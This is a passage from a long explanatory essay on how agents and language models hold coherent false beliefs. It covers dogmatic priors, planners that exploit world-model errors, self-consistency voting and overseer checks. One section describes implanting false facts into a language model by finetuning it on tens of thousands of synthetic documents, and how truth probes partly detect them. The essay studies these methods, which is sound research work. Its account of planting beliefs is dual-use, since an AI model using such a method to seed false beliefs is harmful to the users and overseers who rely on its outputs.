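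Considering more hypotheses does not solve the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives positive probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI may still never learn to act well, because its prior can be dogmatic. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take any computable policy, such as "always use the left door". The construction starts from an ordinary prior over environments and works as follows:

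1. Define an environment called hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward is 0 forever.
2. Combine hell and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so that hell has a probability of about 91%.
3. While the agent uses the left door, hell and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the 91% unchanged.
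4. Using the right door brings nothing with a probability of 91% and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. The agent keeps to the left door as long as it expects more than 0.1 there.

If the left door gives a reward of 0.2 every day and the right door would give 1, this agent never tries the right door. Its beliefs are coherent, and they are accurate about everything it does.

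*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Sooner or later it would pick one that favours the right door, and go through. This remedy assumes that the agent can recover if the experiment goes badly. If hell were real, going through the right door would ruin the agent, and it cannot learn whether hell is real from what it sees at the left door.

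Much more ordinary priors can have a similar effect. In an example based on Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, an automated system decides each week how much to spend on advertising. Sales are a baseline plus an effect for each unit of spending, with some random noise. The system knows that sales have this form, and its prior allows any baseline and any effect. If spending x costs x²/2, the best amount to spend is equal to the effect. Suppose that the baseline and the effect are both 10, but the system has come to believe that they are 34 and 6:

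| | Baseline | Effect | Spending | Average sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system expects | 34 | 6 | 6 | 70 | 52 |
| What happens | 10 | 10 | 6 | 70 | 52 |
| What the best spending would bring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 60 |

Sales match the forecast on average, so the system has no reason to change its beliefs, and it keeps losing 8 a week. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), gives a formula for the many beliefs that persist in this way. In this example, if the believed effect is b, the believed baseline is 10 + 10b − b².

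The system could separate the baseline from the effect by varying its spending, but it changes its spending only when its beliefs change. A small change in belief leads to a small change in spending, which provides even less information, so learning can stop before it reaches the truth. Kaji and colleagues prove that if the action depends smoothly on the system's beliefs and meets one further mild condition, then for almost every true baseline and effect, the system has no chance of learning both. The further condition excludes some rules, such as always aiming for a fixed level of sales, under which the system may well learn the truth. The result covers AI agents that make a recurring decision and maximise each period's payoff separately.

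### Good predictions from false beliefs

The advertising system would mispredict sales as soon as someone changed its budget. Two errors can also cancel out over a whole range of circumstances. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) shows this for people who misjudge their own motives.

In one of their examples, a student keeps going to too many parties. Suppose each party does 10 units of harm to her future. She counts only 70% of that harm when she decides, but thinks she counts 90%. She remembers how often she went out but not exactly why. Because she goes out more than she expected to, she concludes that parties must be more fun than she had thought.

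To see where this ends, suppose that she judges a party half by her impression on the night and half by her belief about parties in general. Her belief then settles at 4 units above the true average enjoyment, which we can call E:

```
what moves her on an average night:       half of E + half of (E + 4) − 7  =  E − 5
what she thinks moves her:                (E + 4) − 9                      =  E − 5
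```

The two results agree on every other night too, because a better or worse impression changes both by the same amount. The student therefore predicts her own behaviour perfectly. Her belief passes what Heidhues and colleagues call a "sanity check", because it best explains her behaviour given what she assumes about her motives. The belief also makes her behave worse. If she knew that she counted only 70% of the harm, she would learn the true enjoyment, and the result would be E − 7.

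Her error shows when circumstances change. If the harm doubled, she would expect the result to fall by 9, but it would fall by only 7, so she would cut back less than she predicted. Heidhues and colleagues see signs of this pattern in a 2022 study of payday loan borrowers. The experienced ones predicted their future borrowing fairly well but wrongly predicted how they would respond to new incentives. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has tested the explanation directly. Still, the example shows why a good forecasting record in stable conditions is weak evidence that the forecaster's beliefs are true.

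### An agent trained inside its own simulation

An early experiment with neural networks shows how badly an agent can do if its model is its only source of experience. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict what would appear next and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the simulated game, and tested it in the real one. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness the simulation contained:

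| Temperature | Average survival in the simulation | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller achieved a nearly perfect score in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which lasted 210 steps on average. This happened because the simulated monsters never fired. A game with harmless monsters is possible, so the model was coherent on this point but wrong. More training inside the simulation could not have revealed the error, because every new experience came from the same model.

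In other respects the model was incoherent. It did not keep track of how many monsters were in the room, and in some early runs the controller learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature left these faults in place but made them harder for the controller to exploit, because the simulated game became more difficult and less predictable. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the simulation and beat the best score of 820 on the public leaderboard.

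### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

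They then trained the network further to state the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that fits formulas to numbers to find the law its answers followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

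The network's errors about gravity were therefore incoherent, because its answers about force could not all be true of one world. If the error had been coherent, all five samples would have led to the same false law, such as a force that weakens with the cube of the distance. Someone who knew no physics could have found the fault by comparing the five formulas. The network was still right about positions, which it was originally trained on, and the incoherence appeared when it had to extend what it had learned to a new question.

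Vafa and colleagues found something closer to a coherent error in networks trained on the board game Othello. They trained the networks on lists of moves and then on reconstructing the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Either board is enough to predict legal moves, but the difference matters for other tasks, such as working out which player has more pieces. Networks whose learning followed the true board more closely did better on those tasks.

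*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits largely to an avoidable problem in how positions entered the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own initially random code. The network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of the coordinates from these codes had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a few blurred clouds of points. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network could not work out a force that depends on distance.

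Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves and added noise to the training examples, so that small errors would not build up. Their networks then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past path, much as Kepler did. When the researchers also restricted a network to the last few positions, it represented gravitational forces internally and predicted from those. The ellipse-fitting network is coherent and accurate, but an ellipse cannot be used to predict what would happen if a second large body came close to the planet.

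### Planners that find a model's errors

A planner uses a world model to search for the actions with the best predicted result. The search favours both good plans and bad plans that the model overrates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in several publicly released models. A standard planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples new sequences similar to those, repeating the process for 30 rounds. In one task, the agent has to go through a door in a wall. The planner's current plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, but in only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcomes kept improving.

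After 30 rounds, the planner failed 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed at most 8%. Several scores based on the model's own predictions were little better than guessing at telling failed plans from successful ones, because the model predicted a normal arrival at the goal in both cases.

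The problem in the wall task came from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both speeds, so it was incoherent, although its error on the usual validation data looked normal. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total action between two successive states. The planner then penalised plans whose actions did not match the states the model predicted for them. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model retrained on corrected positions.

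The check works because the model's predictions conflict with something else in the same data. If the images had contained the same error as the positions, the states and the actions would have matched, and the check would have accepted the bad plans. The check also produced no significant gain in the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one of them the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

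*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such failures. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. This happens whenever a small change to a policy raises its predicted value but lowers its real value. A model can avoid this only if every small change moves the predicted and real values in the same direction, and the paper proves that such a model ranks all policies correctly. So if the agent can vary its policy continuously, any imperfect model is exploitable unless it assigns every policy the same value or its errors leave the policies' order unchanged.

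The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, or that the mistake will be serious. For a weaker form of exploitation, the paper calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Planning less far ahead gives the model's errors less time to build up, just as impatience protected the ticket buyer from its false belief about what would eventually happen.

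### False facts in a language model

Researchers can also create a false belief deliberately and see whether a model corrects it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods:

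- Prompting asserts the claim in the instructions that the model receives.
- Mechanistic editing changes particular weights inside the model, one short statement at a time.
- Synthetic document finetuning begins with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and the researchers train the target model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

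The documents had the deepest effect. After training on them, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries or estimated what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Prompting also affected such tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Editing tended to implant one consequence of the claim and not the others. The documents probably had a deeper effect than the edits because they described a whole alternative world, while the edits changed a few statements and left everything that conflicted with them in place.

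Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would correct itself. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this only slightly reduced its support for the implanted claims. When they showed it a text based on one of the claims and asked what was wrong, it usually missed the falsehood. It also held to most claims through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers. In one case, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

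The implanted claims also resembled true ones inside the model. Truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test on a smaller model used probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. Catching a claim didn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents.

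The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but labelled it false when prompted to criticise a text about it. This model was incoherent, whereas the one with the false baking temperature was close to coherent and wrong. Much more of what a language model has learned depends on the real law of gravity than on the temperature of an oven. Self-scrutiny is therefore most likely to expose falsehoods that conflict with a lot of other knowledge, which are also the ones a human reader would most easily notice.

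## When a language model's agreement with itself is evidence

A language model that has learned a false baking temperature may repeat it every time anyone asks. Many systems nevertheless ask a model the same question several times and rate an answer as more likely to be correct if it recurs. This makes sense only if the model is more likely to repeat a right answer than a wrong one.

### Voters and witnesses

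In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that three voters each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are:

```
0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784
```

If three independent voters each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and with eleven voters the figure is about 92%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

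The gain also vanishes if the voters make the same errors. If all three repeat a newspaper that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time.

Samples from a language model are independent in one sense, since the model produces each answer without seeing the others. But its chance of being right varies from question to question, and this can undo the gain just as the newspaper does. Each of these three imaginary models answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly on average:

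| Model | Chance of a right answer | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 70% | 78.4% |
| B | 100% on 70% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| C | 100% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 70% | 67.6% |

Model B never disagrees with itself, so its agreement carries no information at all.

Epistemologists have discussed the same problem with witnesses in place of voters. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, often compare this fit to agreement between witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently. A false witness could have told many different stories, so two false witnesses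 are unlikely to tell the same one. In 1985 Laurence BonJour claimed that independent agreement can make a story very probable even if no single witness has any credibility.

Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that, under the usual definition of independence, agreement between independent witnesses is no evidence for a story if each witness's report alone is no evidence for it. Suppose a story has a prior probability of 10%, and each independent witness is three times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 25%, two raise it to 50% and three to 75%. If each witness is instead equally likely to tell the story either way, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

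### Coherence as a sign of truth

One might still expect that, with independent and fairly reliable witnesses, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this if it depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Suppose that two witnesses each report a different claim. Let a0, a1 and a2 be the prior probabilities that none, exactly one or both of the claims are false. Then:

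```
r = 1 − (chance of the report if the claim is false
         ÷ chance of the report if the claim is true)

probability that both claims are true
  = a0 / (a0 + a1 × (1 − r) + a2 × (1 − r)²)
```

Here r measures the reliability of the witnesses. Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims:

| Pair | a0 | a1 | a2 | Probability of truth if r = 0.5 | Probability of truth if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
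| X | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 35% | 74% |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 29% | 85% |

Whichever pair a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a counterexample, because Y is more likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable and X is more likely to be true when they are less reliable. X had twice the prior probability of Y, and this reversal disappears if only pairs with equal prior probabilities are compared. But Bovens and Hartmann found sets of three claims with equal prior probabilities whose order also reverses.

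Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* gives a different proof. In the encyclopedia's version, two witnesses report the same claim. If a coherence measure gives these reports different scores at two prior probabilities of the claim, then for some probability that the witnesses are reliable, the claim is less likely to be true in the higher-scoring case.

Defenders of coherentism question the proofs' assumptions. Huemer now rejects his own earlier argument because he thinks it defines independence and lack of credibility wrongly. Others would hold more factors equal before comparing two sets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make coherence a sign of truth by definition. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, accepts the proofs but asks how useful coherence is as a rule of thumb. In Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually the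 more probable one under almost every established measure. Angere's question is the more useful one for a language model. The proofs rule out a guarantee, but agreement may still be a good sign on average, and anyone with an answer key can measure how good a sign it is for a particular model.

### Majority voting over samples

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it can reason its way to different answers to the same question. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency that makes use of this. A program asks the model to reason through the question several times, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

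With enough samples, such a vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. The right answer can therefore win even if most samples are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A large enough vote will almost certainly pick the right one. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will win, and adding samples makes this more certain.

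If a question has only one right answer and two samples differ, we can tell without an answer key that at least one of them is wrong. If all the samples agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. Similarly, finding a contradiction in a theory shows that some part of it is false, but finding none doesn't show that the theory is true.

Language models still contradict themselves. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models about every pair in a set of items, for example which of two events came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no order of events fits its answers. The researchers looked for the order that best fitted each model's answers and counted the answers that conflicted with it. They converted this count into an inconsistency score from 0% (perfectly consistent) to 100%. On three sets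 of 20 dated items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10% and OpenAI's o4-mini between 4% and 15%, while several smaller models scored above 50%. DeepSeek-R1 also inferred that one member of a family tree was both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect score would not show that the order was right. Lin and colleagues imagine a model whose answers never contradict each other but place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre.

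### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that voting cannot catch. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next piece of text, then sampled 15 more answers at random. If all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing, they called this a self-consistent error. They counted two answers as meaning the same thing if each implied the other, which they checked with a language classifier.

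They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, released in 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models grow, repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of their errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors. They scored each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions:

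| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy: how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors because the sampled answers don't vary in meaning. A detector that measured only variation among those same samples could never score such an error as more likely to be wrong than a right answer. At best the two would tie, so the detector's AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors.

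The trained classifier did better, so the model's activations contain some information that its answers don't reveal. But to train the classifier, the researchers needed examples they had already marked as right or wrong.

### How often agreement misleads

The share of errors among high-agreement answers depends on the model and the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions.

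Higher agreement went with more accurate majority answers in every condition, but only weakly. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself the most. At least 80% of its samples matched in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for mini on the same questions. Yet this agreement said little about whether it was right:

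| Model | Majority answers that were right | Majority answers that were right when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time. Prompting mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

The participants had not recorded exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with the versions dated April 2025. Again GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than mini did but was no more accurate. A small test on newer models, with only ten samples per question, had similar results. On 88% of questions, at least 80% of the samples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. GPQA's answer key also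 seems to contain a few mistakes, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, mini's majority answer stayed the same in substance on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D unusually rarely, whatever it contained. Rewording or rearranging a question is therefore a stronger test than repeating it, because it can expose agreement that depends on the question's wording or layout, though not agreement that comes from a false belief about the subject.

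Ding also found that agreement can be used to decide when to stop sampling, which doesn't require trusting it. A program that stopped once the answers agreed needed 60% fewer samples on average, without making more errors.

Voting can even make a model worse on most questions while raising its average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote of 64 on each GPQA Diamond question:

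| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

For example, suppose a model picks the right option 20% of the time and one of the wrong options 50% of the time. Voting lowers its accuracy on that question from 20% to almost 0. If, on another question, it picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, voting raises its accuracy from 40% to almost 100%. A few large gains like the second can outweigh many smaller losses like the first.

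Both models are small and date from 2024, and Llama-3-8B did little better than guessing. Bahuguna tried using the agreement among a few samples to pick out the questions where voting would help, but this was no more accurate than voting on every question. A model's confidence in a particular answer did not help either. When a sample of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next best option, apparently because its reasoning had already determined the answer. Within a single question, this confidence did not distinguish right samples from wrong ones.

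More accurate models can fail this way less often, but checking for agreement still misses many of their errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues reworded each question without changing its meaning, and 60% of all errors occurred where the answers were at least 80% consistent.

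A model's agreement with itself can be strong evidence that an answer is right, even if the model is also consistent on most of its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its answers are consistent on 855 of those and on 60 of the 100 it gets wrong. A consistent answer is then wrong about 7% of the time, and an inconsistent one about 47% of the time. Someone who checked only the 85 inconsistent answers would find 40 errors but miss the other 60.

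### Wrong answers that coincide

Lewis's argument about witnesses assumed that false stories rarely match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured whether this holds for language models, using what the paper calls the collision index. For a given question, this is the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random from the model's samples, are the same. If there are n wrong answers in total, and na of them give answer a, then:

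```
collision index = sum over all wrong answers a of  na × (na − 1) / (n × (n − 1))
```

For example, if five wrong answers split three and two, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all five were the same and 0 if they were all different.

The index determines how strongly a match between two samples indicates that they are right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Two samples are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If two wrong answers match 10% of the time, a matching pair is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016), or 96%. If they match 75% of the time, that probability falls to 75%.

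Althoubi tested how reasoning affects the index by using Qwen3, a 2025 family of models whose reasoning users can switch on and off without changing the weights. Comparing separate models would not have isolated the effect of reasoning, because models that reason at length before they answer usually differ from others in many ways, including their training data. The test covered an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The whole study, which included four other models, drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from every model and mode, or 74,944 in all.

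In this table, the number before each arrow is with reasoning off, and the number after it is with reasoning on. A problem counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its samples were right.

| Problems | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
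| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, since they involve only two sets of weights, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The problems that a model still gets wrong with reasoning on might also tend to attract one particular wrong answer. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model had produced at least two wrong answers both with reasoning on and with it off. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

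Reasoning therefore makes wrong answers harder to outvote, but it also makes them rarer. Voting can change the outcome mainly on problems that the model gets mostly wrong, and reasoning reduced their share from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four sets, voting removed a larger share of the errors for the reasoning models. So the concentration does little harm overall, although when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree.

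Agreement remained a good signal in this study. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was above 0.9 on MATH-500, with reasoning on or off, and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the other problems taken together. The AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on. Althoubi found that giving more weight to confident samples was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

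Bahuguna found that agreement could not show when to vote, and Althoubi presents the concentration of errors as the missing explanation. This explanation may apply to reasoning models, but it cannot account for Bahuguna's results, because neither model in that study is a reasoning model.

### Models that review their own work

A model can also agree with itself by approving what it has written. Many automated systems rely on this, as when a coding agent reviews a change it wrote. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models approved their own output, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and it is consistent if it chooses that option when it answers the new question. Other tests ask it to produce an example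 of a concept, or an argument with a specified flaw, and later to judge whether the output fits the description.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' medical exam scores. They estimate that a 0.1 rise in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

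This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The link comes from comparing only ten models, and individual models did not make significantly more mistakes with the medical concepts they applied more consistently. Much of the link depended on one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that readily accepts incomplete reasoning will score as consistent, and it may also give medical advice that leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistent use of a concept from a general tendency to approve. Either way, the result is a reason not to choose a model for unsupervised work just because it approves its own output.

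### Training on agreement

Developers can also train a model on its own majority answers. The training program samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and adjusts the model to give it more often. The method needs no answer key, so it can use any question.

The three imaginary models from the start of this section show what can happen. Suppose that training succeeds completely, so that each model always gives the answer it used to give most often:

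| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on every question | 70% | 100% |
| B: 100% on 70% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| C: 100% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 70% | 50% |

Model A learns to do reliably what it could already do most of the time. Model C used to get the harder half of the questions right 40% of the time, and after training it gets none of them right. Agreement rises to 100% in both, so a developer who tracked only agreement could not tell which had improved. Model B already agreed with itself fully, and training changes nothing.

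Real models are mixtures of these cases. If training made Qwen2.5-7B always give its majority answer on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy would rise from 34.2% to about 36.9%, going by Bahuguna's figures. The model would then be unanimous on every question and wrong on 63% of them. Before training, fewer than 75% of its samples agreed on 139 of the 198 questions, which gave some warning of error. In Althoubi's study, a vote of eight raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 84.4% to 89.4% on MATH-500. Training it the same way would therefore bring a larger gain, but its remaining errors would also become unanimous. These figures cover only the questions used in training, which could improve or worsen a model's answers to other questions.

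Training can also use agreement without rewarding it. Althoubi describes work by Li and colleagues (2026), who measured how often Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were right and how concentrated their wrong answers were. They then trained the models to state confidence that reflected both. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 25.4 to 6.4 percentage points. Their method can identify a question on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because it compares the model's sampled answers with known correct ones.

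## What an outside check can add

A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass any test based on its own samples, but one comparison with an answer key reveals the error. Similarly, a false axiom that would never lead to a contradiction within its own theory can contradict a truth that someone else supplies.

### True statements from outside

A theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic is Σ1-sound if and only if adding all true Π1 statements to T leaves it consistent. Salehi notes that the same holds at every level, with Σn in place of Σ1 and Πn in place of Π1. The proof for Σ1 has two halves:

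1. Suppose that T proves a false Σ1 statement, such as "p halts". Then "p never halts" is a true Π1 statement, and adding it to T produces a contradiction.
2. Suppose that adding all the true Π1 statements produces a contradiction. The proof of that contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of them, and together these amount to a single true Π1 statement A. T therefore proves not-A, which is a false Σ1 statement.

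The first half shows that one added statement is enough to expose the error if it is the right one. Con(PA) immediately contradicts U, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), but not V, the theory PA + ¬Con(ZFC), which is wrong about a search for a contradiction in ZFC instead. To expose V, the overseer has to supply Con(ZFC) or another statement that contradicts V.

No program can list exactly the true Π1 statements, so an overseer has to establish them one at a time. A programmer can show that a loop never ends by finding an invariant. Gentzen proved Con(PA), and a set theorist who accepts an inaccessible cardinal can prove Con(ZFC). Both consistency proofs rely on assumptions that the agent does not share and that someone might reasonably doubt.

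The overseer may also be mistaken. If it supplies "p never halts" when p in fact halts at step 5,000, every theory that contains Robinson arithmetic will contradict it, including the sound ones. A contradiction therefore shows that the agent or the overseer is wrong, but not which. Running p will eventually settle the disagreement if the agent is right that p halts, but if the overseer is right, p will run forever without settling it.

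### Asking for a number

The overseer can also ask the agent for a witness, here a step by which p will have halted. If the agent answers "5,000", it has made a bounded claim, and a consistent theory cannot prove a false bounded claim. So if p searches for a contradiction in PA, an agent that reasons with U cannot prove any such answer, as long as it has to write the number in digits.

The agent should give the number in digits, because if it may describe the number in words, it can answer that the search halts by step k, where k is the first step at which it halts. U proves that such a k exists, but the overseer learns nothing new from the answer. "The number that program q prints" is no better if q might run forever. An expression like 10^100 is also acceptable, because anyone can turn it into digits by a calculation that is sure to end.

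If the overseer already knows that the agent's theory is consistent, it can accept a proof that p halts within 10^100 steps, although nobody could run p for that long. Otherwise, it has to check the claim by running p itself, which is feasible only if the bound on the number of steps is small enough.

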